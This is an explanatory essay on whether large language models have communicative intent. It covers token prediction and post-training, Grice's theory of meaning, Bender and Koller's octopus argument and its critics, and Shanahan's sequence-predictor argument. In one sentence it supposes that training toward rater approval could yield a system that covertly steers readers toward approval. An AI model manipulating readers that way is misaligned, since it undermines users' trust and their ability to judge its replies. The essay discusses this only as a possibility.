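# Do large language models have communicative intent? Shanahan's sequence-predictor argument and its critics

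## What language models do and what communicative intent is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such a network. Communicative intent is a speaker's intention to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Speakers have it when they tell, ask or promise somebody something. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree over whether chatbots ever have it. The question also matters for theories of meaning, because an influential tradition in the philosophy of language explains what words mean in terms of what speakers intend.

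In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) illustrates the question with two short conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice asks the same question of BOT, an invented question-answering program built on a language model. BOT also answers Burundi.

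Bob and BOT both give true answers, which would look almost the same in a transcript. Bob, perhaps unlike BOT, believes that a person has asked him a question, that she will hear his reply and that it will affect what she believes, and he speaks to let her know something. Shanahan calls this Bob's communicative intent and holds that a simple system like BOT has none. Judging that claim requires knowing how BOT gets from the question to the answer and what would count as communicative intent in that process.

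### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the basic operation with the words "so long and thanks for". Given that context, the model in the example assigns "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. In symbols, it computes p(w | context), the probability of a word w given the words so far. A real model assigns some probability to every entry in its vocabulary.

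A program usually turns these probabilities into text by sampling. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and lays the probabilities end to end along that interval, so that a draw below .44 gives "all", one between .44 and .77 gives "the", and so on. If the draw gives "all", the program adds that word to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. In the same illustration, the probabilities for the next word are then .77 for "the", .17 for "your", .04 for "our" and .02 for "of". The chance of getting "all the" is .44 × .77, or about .34, and the chance of any longer passage is likewise the product of the probabilities at each step. Because the draws are random, the same prompt may produce different text the second time.

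The program can also adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T. Course slides from the University of Washington give the formula, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the .44 for "all" rises to .58 and the .08 for "that" falls to .02. At T = 2, they become .35 and .15 instead. The program adjusts the probabilities and chooses among them without changing the network that produced them.

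Strictly, language models predict tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Tokens need not match the units into which a linguist would divide a word. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a training program feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each prediction, the program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continued with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continued with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The program then adjusts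 the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller.

That score is calculated without reference to a reader or to truth, but a network trained on it can still learn more than trivia about word order. Jurafsky and Martin give sentences whose last word is hard to predict without further knowledge. One ends with the square root of 4, and another with the name of the person who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A network that predicts such endings well has learned some arithmetic and literary history, in whatever form it holds them.

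### From a predictor to a chatbot

A network that continues text needs additional programming to hold a conversation. Shanahan points out that a question followed by its answer, with nothing to mark who is speaking, may not be a very likely sequence of words. But the training text contains plenty of plays and screenplays, so BOT's program presents the exchange as a script. It starts with a hidden passage that introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent. The passage includes two questions with correct answers, one about 2 + 2 and one about where Einstein was born. The program then adds Alice's question and BOT's name, leaving the reply blank. The most likely continuation of this script is the right answer. Left running, a pretrained model would probably write the user's next question too, so the program has to cut it off.

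Present-day chatbots use a more elaborate version of the same process. The program assembles a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see, thousands of tokens long in Claude's case), the conversation so far and the new question. It splits this text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, from which the network computes probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the network produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. Only the text passes from one turn to the next. When Alice asks a second question, the program supplies the earlier exchange again, because the weights have not changed and contain no record of it.

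What Jurafsky and Martin call an agent can also output commands, such as a web search. The surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the loop continues. A 2026 system may spend hours in this loop writing software or sending email, whereas BOT produced one sentence.

The hidden script had limited effect, and developers now rely mainly on further training. Early pretrained models often failed to treat an instruction as an instruction. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a model was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it continued with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable guess about how a page might continue, but it was useless as a reply.

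Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, repairs this in stages. Developers first train the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The network still learns by predicting tokens, but training scores only its predictions of the response tokens. Next, developers use pairs of candidate replies ranked by people or other models, and raise the probability of the preferred reply while lowering that of the other. The preferred reply is not always good. In one pair that the textbook adapts from a public dataset, the preferred answer to whether ketchup counts as a smoothie is false. In the last stage, the network attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and the training program rewards correct responses.

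This complicates the phrase "next-token predictor". Shanahan holds that a post-trained model still models the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed" towards what raters approve of. In one sense he is plainly right that little has changed, because the network still takes in tokens and gives probabilities for the next. But those probabilities now reflect what raters preferred and, after the last stage, what solved the problem, rather than how an ordinary human text would continue. The solution may be something no text in the training data contained. Anyone who argues from "it only predicts text" to a conclusion about intent has to say whether the argument rests on the form of the output or the goal of the training, and it is stronger if it rests on the form.

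People in this debate use "the model" to mean several things. The *bare model* is the trained network without any program around it, which Shanahan calls the "bare-bones LLM". The *whole system* is the network together with the program that samples from it, manages the turns and gives it tools. A *pretrained model* is a network that has been trained only to predict text. The network inside Claude, taken by itself, is a bare model but not a pretrained one, because it has had further training. When Alice types her question, she is dealing with the whole system. The bare model outputs a long list of numbers, in which the number for "Burundi" should be high, rather than the word itself.

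### Grice on meaning something

The standard account of communicative intent, which Bob has, comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, whose paper *Meaning* (1957) begins by separating two uses of the verb "mean". In the first, which Grice called natural meaning, spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles. In the second, non-natural meaning, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. We can also ask what somebody meant by the rings, but not what somebody meant by the spots.

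Bob's reply has both kinds of meaning. If he hesitates before the word "Burundi", the hesitation may mean that he is unsure, in the way that spots mean measles. His words mean that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and they would mean this even if he were wrong.

Grice first considered a causal account of non-natural meaning, which he took from the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson. Roughly, a sign means something if it tends to produce a certain attitude in an audience and tends to come from that attitude in a speaker. Grice's counterexample was evening dress. Men who expect to spend the evening dancing tend to put on tail coats, and anyone who sees them dressing can guess where they are going. Yet putting on a tail coat doesn't mean, in the non-natural sense, that one is going to a dance. A chatbot's sentences also produce beliefs in readers, and many of them match the facts because the training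 text did. By Grice's standard, that would not be enough to give the sentences non-natural meaning.

He then built his own account by adding intentions one at a time, with a case to show why each is needed. Suppose a man leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect B. He intends to produce a belief, but he tells the detective nothing, since the trick works only if the detective doesn't see the intention. So telling someone something also requires intending them to recognise that intention. Even this isn't enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, he surely intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends it, but he has let her see it for herself rather than told her.

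Grice uses two cases to show what is missing. In one, a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X. In the other, he draws Mr X a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident, so the man's intention in showing it hardly matters to its effect. But the drawing gives Mr X grounds for suspicion only if he thinks the man is informing him, rather than doodling or making art. Grice held that the man means something by the drawing but not by showing the photograph.

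Out of this comes an analysis with three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending

1. that an audience respond in a certain way;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that the recognition be part of the audience's reason for responding that way.

The word "reason" in the last clause follows P. F. Strawson's 1964 restatement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005). Grice himself wrote "by means of", though he too insisted that recognition must work as a reason and not merely as a cause. For example, if a man were made so that he blushed whenever he recognised a particular grunt as a signal to blush, that would not give the grunt a meaning.

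Bob's answer satisfies these clauses. He wants Alice to believe that Burundi is the country to the south, and he intends her to recognize that he wants this. He answers her question to her face, without concealing his intentions. He also expects her to believe it partly because he is evidently telling her. The sound of the word "Burundi" doesn't show where the country is, so if Alice thought he was reading the word off a crossword, she would have no reason to change her mind about the map. If he had silently held up an atlas, the case would be closer to the photograph, because the atlas would have shown her where Burundi is whatever he intended.

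The clauses concern what Bob intends and don't require him to succeed. Alice wasn't satisfied and went to check with BOT, but Bob still meant what he said. Grice later changed the first clause for statements, so that the speaker intends the hearer to think the speaker believes something. Bob's "I think it's Burundi" fits that version rather well, since Alice can accept that this is what Bob thinks and still look for a better authority.

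Alice may believe BOT's answer because programs of this sort usually get geography right. If so, she is using BOT as she would use an atlas, and her belief doesn't depend on anyone intending her to have it. She can learn from BOT even if BOT hasn't told her anything in Grice's sense. So the usefulness of the answer, which nobody disputes, can't settle whether there was an intent behind it.

For Grice, the response a speaker intends to produce need not be a belief; it can be an action. A policeman who waves a car down means something by it, because the driver stops on seeing what he wants, whereas a policeman who stands in front of the car means nothing by standing there, because the driver would stop anyway. Grice also doesn't require speakers to spell out their intentions to themselves. He wrote that explicitly formulated intentions are rare, and that without them we presume a speaker intends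 what people normally intend by those words, and look to the circumstances when in doubt. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. This gives some room to those who want to attribute intentions to machines, since it would be unfair to demand of BOT a silent inner declaration that Bob doesn't make either. But the presumption only helps us work out which intention a speaker has once we already take him to be the kind of thing that has intentions.

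Later philosophers found problems with the details of Grice's analysis. Suppose someone who has forgotten an acquaintance's name asks a friend, who says "Rose", knowing that the sound will jog her memory. He has told her the name, but he doesn't intend his intention to serve as her reason for believing it, so the third clause fails. Stephen Schiffer, who did much to develop Grice's programme, proposed replacing that clause with a looser condition about evidence. He also argued that the clauses let in too much, using the case of a woman at the piano who sings raucously to get rid of a visitor. She wants him to leave because he sees that she wants him gone, but she also wants him to think she is relying on the noise. Her intentions satisfy all three clauses, yet she is still being somewhat underhand. Schiffer concluded that the intentions behind an act of meaning must all be open, with speaker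 and audience sharing knowledge of them. Another objection is that even the original clauses demand too much of ordinary speakers.

These repairs leave the core of the account intact. As Harris puts it in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, one speaks in order to have a certain effect on the addressee's mind, partly by revealing that intention to the addressee. To find communicative intent in a chatbot, we would have to find that it aims to affect another mind and pursues that aim openly.

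### Four neighbours of communicative intent

"Intentionality" is a technical term in philosophy, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as its nearest synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality warns readers not to confuse it with the ordinary word "intention". Bob's belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda is about Burundi even while he is asleep and telling nobody. An intention is always about something, so anything with communicative intent has aboutness, but something can have aboutness without communicative intent. If someone showed that a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, represent where countries lie, that would be a finding about aboutness. It would not by itself be evidence of communicative intent, since an atlas also represents where countries lie and has no communicative intent.

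Conventional meaning is easy to mistake for communicative intent, because speakers so often mean just what their words mean. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish the two in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper that Shanahan relies on. They define the conventional meaning of an expression as whatever stays constant across all its contexts of use. A listener combines that constant with what she knows about the situation and the speaker to work out what the speaker is trying to get across. Conventional meaning and intent can differ without anyone noticing. In an example from Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a doctor means to send his child the reminder "don't forget the test at 4pm" but accidentally sends it to a nurse. The nurse gives a patient a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed instructions,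 though the doctor intended no such instruction. So "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda" may have its usual English meaning when it appears on Alice's screen, but that doesn't settle whether anyone, or anything, meant it.

A system can pursue a goal without communicating. A chess program that gives up a knight to force mate six moves later is, in some useful sense, acting towards an end, but it isn't telling anyone anything. The same can be true when the goal is to influence someone. Grice imagines getting a very greedy man out of a room by throwing a pound note through the window. Grice means nothing by the throw, because the man leaves to get the money, not because he recognises that Grice wants him gone. Pointing at the door would be different, because it would rely on the man recognising what Grice wanted. Post-training a language model towards replies that raters prefer might well produce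 a system that steers readers towards approval, and that steering could work entirely without readers recognising its purpose.

In ordinary speech, Harris treats a communicative intention as one part of a larger plan: a person who asks you to buy him a drink wants you to form the intention to buy it because he wants the drink. If a software agent works for hours towards a result and reports on its progress, its plan would be evidence that it has a goal. Communicative intent also requires that the agent intend readers to recognise the intention behind its reports.

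Finally, communicative intent is different from skill at grasping what other people intend. Bender and Koller define understanding as the step from an expression to the intent behind it, which is the hearer's task, while having an intent and finding words for it is the speaker's. Someone who overhears Bob talking to Alice on a train can work out what he is telling her without wanting to tell anyone anything. The skills do overlap. Harris counts recognising a communicative intention as an advanced form of mindreading, the capacity to infer what others think and want, and he notes that speakers need mindreading too, because designing a good utterance requires predicting how the addressee will take it. A chatbot's success at spotting hints or requests is therefore relevant to whether it could shape a message for someone, but even a perfect score would not show that it intends to communicate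 anything.

### Four questions in one

The question "Does a language model have communicative intent?" combines several questions, and people on opposite sides often answer different ones.

1. *Is there an aim?* Something has to play the part that wanting Alice to know plays in Bob: a state that is there before the words or alongside them, and that guides which words come out. Here the arguments concern what entitles anyone to speak of a machine's aims at all, and whether the network settles on what to say before its tokens appear one by one.

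2. *Is there an audience in view?* Grice's clauses require an aim directed at somebody's response and at her recognition of the aim. A system could plan its sentences far ahead and still have nothing corresponding to Alice. It could also adjust its wording to suit Alice while having no purpose that the adjustment served.

3. *Whose aim is it?* The network, the whole system, the helpful character that BOT's hidden script describes, the company that did the post-training and the person who wrote the system prompt are all candidates. Shanahan's doubts about the first of these do not automatically carry over to the rest, and a company may have intentions in releasing a chatbot without having any about Burundi.

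4. *Does meaning depend on it?* Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that cannot all be true: that what chatbots produce is meaningful, that it could be meaningful only if chatbots had communicative intentions, and that chatbots have none. They leave aside whether Claude itself means anything by its sentences, and ask only about the sentences. Someone who gives up the second claim can agree with Shanahan about BOT and still hold that BOT's answer was true.

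## Bender and Koller's argument that meaning cannot be learned from form

By 2020, researchers and journalists were regularly writing that language models "understood" or "comprehended" text. Bender and Koller wrote *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) to argue against this. Their thesis is that a system trained only on form, the observable side of language such as marks, sounds or bytes, can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They claim that such a system can't work out what somebody meant by their words, which is a claim about reading rather than speaking. People often cite the paper to show that language models have no communicative intent of their own, but that conclusion needs further premises.

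### The premises

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent that someone can use it to convey. "It's cold in here" belongs to several pairs, because a speaker may use it to report the temperature or to get a window closed. Understanding an utterance means finding the right i for a given e. The intents concern something outside language, such as a window, a bank account or a world the speaker has imagined.

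Conventional meaning is a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, where S is the set of constant, or "standing", meanings. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression e whose standing meaning s is suitable for expressing i in that situation, and the hearer recovers s from e and uses it to infer i. Bender and Koller argue that a standing meaning needs an interpretation, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true of some state of affairs. Otherwise, translating English into logical formulas would only replace some symbols with others.

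Bender and Koller's remaining premise is that a language model is trained only on string prediction. They apply the term to any such system, whether it works with characters, words or sentences, and whether or not it takes them in order. The training data contains an enormous number of e's but no i's or s's. Since M and C each relate expressions to something missing from the data, Bender and Koller conclude that the system can learn neither relation.

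A simple example, with objects standing in for intents, shows why this is plausible. Let M contain the pairs ("coconut", coconuts) and ("mango", mangoes), and let M′ contain the same words with the fruits swapped. If we keep only the words, M and M′ give the same list, so nobody could tell from the list which relation produced it. Real text also shows which words occur together and in what order, and most replies to Bender and Koller concern how many wrong pairings this extra structure can rule out.

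### The octopus and the Java program

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is the octopus test. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't visit or see the islands, taps the cable on the sea floor. He knows no English at first but is very good at statistics, and he eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. He then gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

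At first A and O exchange small talk. Bender and Koller accept that O might manage this, since small talk is mainly social and a reply only has to fit what came before.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks how B got on and what could be improved. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't build one. But he has noticed that B often praised A's projects when similar words came up, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this as a sensible answer. Bender and Koller say that if she does, the reply's meaning comes entirely from her.

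Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer now requires matching words to things, as well as some ingenuity. Bender and Koller say O would fail here, exposing his deception.

In a footnote, Bender and Koller report trying the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt produced text that was funnier but no more useful.

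Bender and Koller also make their argument without the islands and the bear, using the programming language Java. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model has no access to a compiler or to any particular program's inputs and outputs. They hold that if we then asked the model to run a program and give the output, it couldn't, because the text of a program doesn't include information about how to execute it.

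### How the prediction has fared

Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, stresses that these stories are illustrations, not diagnostic tests. Bender and Koller infer that O lacks meaning from their premises about his data, not from his failure with the bear. They therefore predict that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose him. This prediction is hard to refute but weak, because O could pass any particular test and still fail a harder one.

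Some of Bender and Koller's more specific predictions soon failed. They had argued that simple arithmetic was beyond not just GPT-2 but "any pure LM". Within months, as Michael recounts, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave their prompts to GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI that was also trained only to predict text. It got the arithmetic right and produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael wasn't impressed by the advice, since GPT-3 had probably seen similar guidance from the National Park Service and Branwen had to engineer the prompt. His complaint was fair in 2020, but today's chatbots don't need engineered prompts. They can criticise a catapult design they have never seen, and they can often work out what a short program will print by reading it. The octopus test no longer predicts which conversations would expose a machine.

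The failure of the forecast doesn't by itself refute the argument. Most of today's systems have had kinds of training that Bender and Koller's definition excludes, so they aren't comparable to the octopus. GPT-3 does fit the definition, which makes it a harder case for their argument.

Michael also questions whether GPT-2's bad answers were evidence at all. GPT-2 learned to continue web text, and a web page that opens with a cry for help about a bear may well be a story, so asking the model for advice gives it a task it wasn't trained for. He cites an experiment by Allyson Ettinger on BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, whose top suggestion for "A robin is not a ___" was "robin". Michael suggests reading this as something like a lack of desire to state truths rather than a lack of ability, though he calls both words metaphors. This defends the model's grasp of language but makes it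 harder to credit the model with intent, because a system that has the information and still produces whatever usually comes next isn't trying to tell A how to survive.

### What can be recovered from text

Bender and Koller conclude that speakers' intents cannot be learned from the data because the intents are not in the data. Michael objects that statisticians learn about unobserved things all the time. In a hidden Markov model, for instance, a sequence of hidden states produces a sequence of observations, and one can often work out the hidden structure from the observations alone. One then needs only a small key to match the recovered states to the real ones. Speakers' intents are among the hidden causes of text, and the computer scientist Jacob Andreas has argued that language models infer them.

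Michael imagines that O has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed-out, without knowing what any of those six terms refer to. O then swims to the surface, where A shows him examples of the six. He can now pick out lavender, though nobody has ever shown it to him. Michael concludes that O must have learned what "lavender" means partly underwater and partly on land. Bender granted something similar in the online discussion of the paper, saying that a "toe hold" plus the structure of language could in principle take a learner a long way.

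Experiments have since produced something close to this. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite work by Abdou and colleagues, in which a text-only model recovered much of the geometry of colour space, and by Patel and Pavlick, in which a few grounded examples were enough to align models' concepts with real ones.

Newer experiments are directly relevant to one version of Bender and Koller's octopus test. They imagine a system trained on English text and, separately, on a large collection of unconnected photographs. The system should be unable to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing in its training links the word "dog" to any of the shapes. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to make such a link without any paired examples.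 Their method compares distances. A language model may place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "truck", and a vision model may do the same with the pictures. The method searches for the pairing of words with picture classes that makes the two sets of distances agree best. With ten words and ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough to check them all.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, report that this approach found up to 100% of the correct pairs in a ten-class trial. A classifier built the same way correctly labelled 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. They attribute the match to a common cause: mountains and trails occur together in people's experience, so the words appear together in their writing and the things appear together in their photographs. The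 method starts with ten words and ten kinds of picture that the researchers know to correspond, which Bender and Koller's imagined system doesn't get. The result is still evidence against the view that unpaired text and images leave the pairing completely undetermined.

Unit tests offer a more direct answer to the Java case. These are short pieces of code that check whether other code works, and GitHub has many of them. A line such as `assertEquals(f(x), 12)` checks that f(x) equals 12. Since most such lines are correct, a model given the line up to the comma usually has to work out f(x) to predict what follows. Bender and Koller anticipated this point, replying that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would already give it partial grounding. Michael finds this unconvincing because nobody has to point the tests out. They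 are among the tokens to be predicted, and a learner that looks for regularities will benefit from predicting them correctly.

How much could a learner get out of such tests in principle? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, where the context is the text on either side of e. The learner may ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

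ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

This is generous, since it amounts to having every possible unit test. After finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation of e. It succeeds if comparing the representations of any two expressions, without further questions, shows whether they have the same value in any context where both make sense.

In one class of languages, a learner can work out from text alone which expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call these languages strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in plain arithmetic. Given "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each equals "2+6". It stops at the first match, which here would be "8", and records that string's position in the list. "4+4" leads to the same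 position, so the learner correctly treats the two expressions as equal.

Success is no longer guaranteed for languages in which the same expression can have different values in different places. The proof uses small Python programs containing a hidden constant M. Each program picks a number n and defines a function, `leq()`, that returns True if n < M. Suppose M is infinite, so `leq()` always returns True, and the learner checks several values of n, the largest of which is 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001. The learner must therefore form the same representations in both cases, even though at n = 2,000 the function returns True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001. Asking more questions doesn't help, because some finite M larger than every n checked would always give the same answers as an infinite M.

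Merrill and colleagues read this as strengthening Bender and Koller's case, and add that the result would still hold if the oracle revealed what speakers intended rather than what expressions stand for. But the proof requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. They note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The difficulty also isn't specific to text, because someone who had run a thousand of these programs and watched the results, but couldn't look up M, could not rule out a larger finite value either. They prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder than code. Their theorem shows that tests don't always determine meaning exactly, which doesn't imply that a model trained on ordinary text would learn little.

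Michael's doubt about causes is more useful to Bender and Koller in practice. Programmers choose which cases to test, and people write about what they find worth mentioning, so the phrase "black sheep" appears in print more often than it would if writers mentioned sheep of each color in proportion to how many there are. If such habits are systematic, a learner that can only observe may be unable to distinguish their effects from facts about the world. It might need to intervene, for instance by running a program that nobody has tested.

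### Whether meaning has to reach the world

Piantadosi and Hill question the argument's definition of meaning rather than its claim about learning. They take the octopus test to assume that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to, and give examples in which it seems not to. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though we can't point to either. A country might issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or too small to see, or bigger than a house, and we would still recognise them as stamps, because we know that people pay for stamps and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. On this view, called *conceptual role theory*, a concept's meaning lies largely in its connections with other concepts. For example, most people who can use f = ma have little idea what force or mass ultimately consists of, but they know how the three terms are related.

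Connections of this kind leave traces in text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these connections from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Gravity isn't among the measurements, but it produced them. They accept that the octopus lacks some knowledge, such as what a coconut looks like, but they liken it to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew about H₂O, and who had an incomplete concept rather than none.

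This only partly answers Bender and Koller. Their relation M pairs expressions with intents, and they allow those intents to concern abstract or imaginary things, so a word without a referent is not a counterexample. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the further difficulty that even inferentialism, a related theory that explains meaning by the inferences an expression takes part in, needs some contact with the world. Someone who knows how to use "this is a cat" can say it when they see a cat and act appropriately when they hear it, but the octopus can do neither. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, so without it the octopus's concepts are poorer but not empty.

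Much of this disagreement is about what counts as meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the possible answers using Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning is only reference, a text-only model's representations have none, unless they acquire it indirectly, perhaps through the community whose words the model learned. If meaning also includes sense, they may have some. Researchers have been similarly divided. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial way.

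### Training on more than text

Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only on string prediction. They said that form combined with suitable grounding data might be enough to learn meaning, to the extent that the data reflect people's intents. Developers have since added several kinds of such data. Captioned images pair words with pictures of what they describe. Instructions with good responses pair a request with something that satisfies it, and ratings show which of two replies a person preferred. An agent that writes a Java program, runs it and reads the error message gets the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller's hypothetical Java learner lacked.

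So the argument as stated has little bearing on the chatbots people now use. The blog post *polly wants a better argument* criticizes people for using it to dismiss all large language models, including those that meet Bender and Koller's own criteria for grounding. This is a fair criticism of how people use the argument, but not of the argument itself.

Defenders of the argument can still question how much of anybody's intent the new data contain. A photograph of a dog doesn't show why someone mentioned the dog. A rating records that a person liked a reply, and raters sometimes like false replies. But the instruction data are harder to dismiss. Models trained on them carry out a request, whereas a pretrained model may just add another request. The trained models therefore have at least a working grasp of one large part of M, the part that connects an instruction with what the person giving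 it wants done.

### From failing to understand to having no intent

Even if the original argument were sound and a text-only system could never recover what people mean, it wouldn't follow that the system had no intent of its own. A traveller who knows no Japanese can't understand the waiter, but he can intend to ask for water and do so by pointing at an empty glass. The octopus also has intentions. He is lonely, and he wants A to keep writing and to think that he is B. Bender and Koller give him these aims in telling the story, and he still has them if he fails to learn M.

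The octopus can't intend to tell A something about coconuts by using the word "coconut", since he has no idea that the word has anything to do with them. If a speaker must grasp what a word is for to mean something by it, then a speaker who hasn't learned M can't mean what his words conventionally mean. But the octopus plainly has aims from other sources, so to conclude that a language model has no communicative intent at all, one must add that the model has no such aims.

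A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) supplied a premise of this kind in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper deals with other risks of large models, such as their environmental impact and the biases in their training text, but its title gave the debate its best-known phrase. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, as the sampling of tokens is. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They said outright that the resulting text isn't grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because "the training data never included sharing ..." and the machine can't do so.

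Bender and Koller also explained why readers might think otherwise. People are so used to finding intent behind sentences in their own language that they find it whether or not it is there. This is a good reason not to treat fluent text as proof of intent, but it doesn't show that intent is absent.

The argument therefore depends on the point about training, which assumes that a system can't come to share thoughts with a listener unless its data included examples of doing so. Piantadosi and Hill reject that assumption. They argue that we can't tell what capacities a system has from its training data or its objective, and must look at how its internal states relate to each other. They also separate two kinds of intent. *Semantic intent* requires only that words come from an internal representation of what they are to express, and they think language models have it to the extent that the models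 have conceptual roles. *Pragmatic intent* requires planning to achieve something by speaking. They are more cautious about this kind, calling it "probable" that large models plan implicitly. Neither kind is as demanding as Grice's, since a system could plan a sentence in detail without intending anyone to recognise why it was speaking. But if models do plan, we can't infer from how they were trained that they have no aims.

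Post-training has weakened the 2021 premise further. A system trained on people's ratings of its replies has had some contact with listeners, if only through a score. According to the blog post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, has since distinguished language models from the AI systems built around them and no longer counts those systems as stochastic parrots.

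Bender has maintained her position. In 2025, she took the sceptical side against OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck in a public debate on whether chatbots understand, which the Computer History Museum staged and describes in *Parrots vs. Sparks*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, and classes large language models among machines for generating synthetic media. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe such systems by what people build and use them to do, and to assign agency to the people. This advice is sensible if the systems have no intentions, but it assumes that they have none and so can't support that claim.

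## Shanahan's argument that a sequence predictor has no communicative intent

Shanahan cites Bender and Koller when he writes that BOT has no communicative intent, but he doesn't adopt their theory of meaning. *Talking About Large Language Models* takes no position on whether a model's words mean anything. Shanahan starts from what a language model does when someone asks it a question, and he warns against describing this in words we normally use for people. The paper dates from December 2022 and appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2024. Most of it concerns knowledge, belief and reasoning. Shanahan gives communicative intent only a few sentences, which rely on what he says about knowledge.

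### The argument in steps

Put together, those passages give roughly this argument:

1. The bare model does one thing: given some text, it works out which words are likely to come next.
2. To answer Alice with communicative intent, a speaker must know that a person asked the question and will receive the answer. The speaker must also have some idea of what she wants to know and how the answer will affect her beliefs.
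3. The bare model knows none of this.
4. The program that manages the turns of the conversation does nothing that could count as communicative intent either.
5. So BOT, which consists of a bare model and such a program, has no communicative intent.

Shanahan illustrates the opening premise with some prompts. Suppose we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and get back "Neil Armstrong". He says this apparent question about history is really, in an important sense, a question about which words are most likely to follow those words in a vast body of public text. In the same way, "Twinkle twinkle" produces "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" produces "the Shire". The bare model performs the same operation each time, although to us Armstrong's walk is a fact about the real Moon, Frodo's return is a fact about an invented world,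 and "little star" is just how the rhyme goes.

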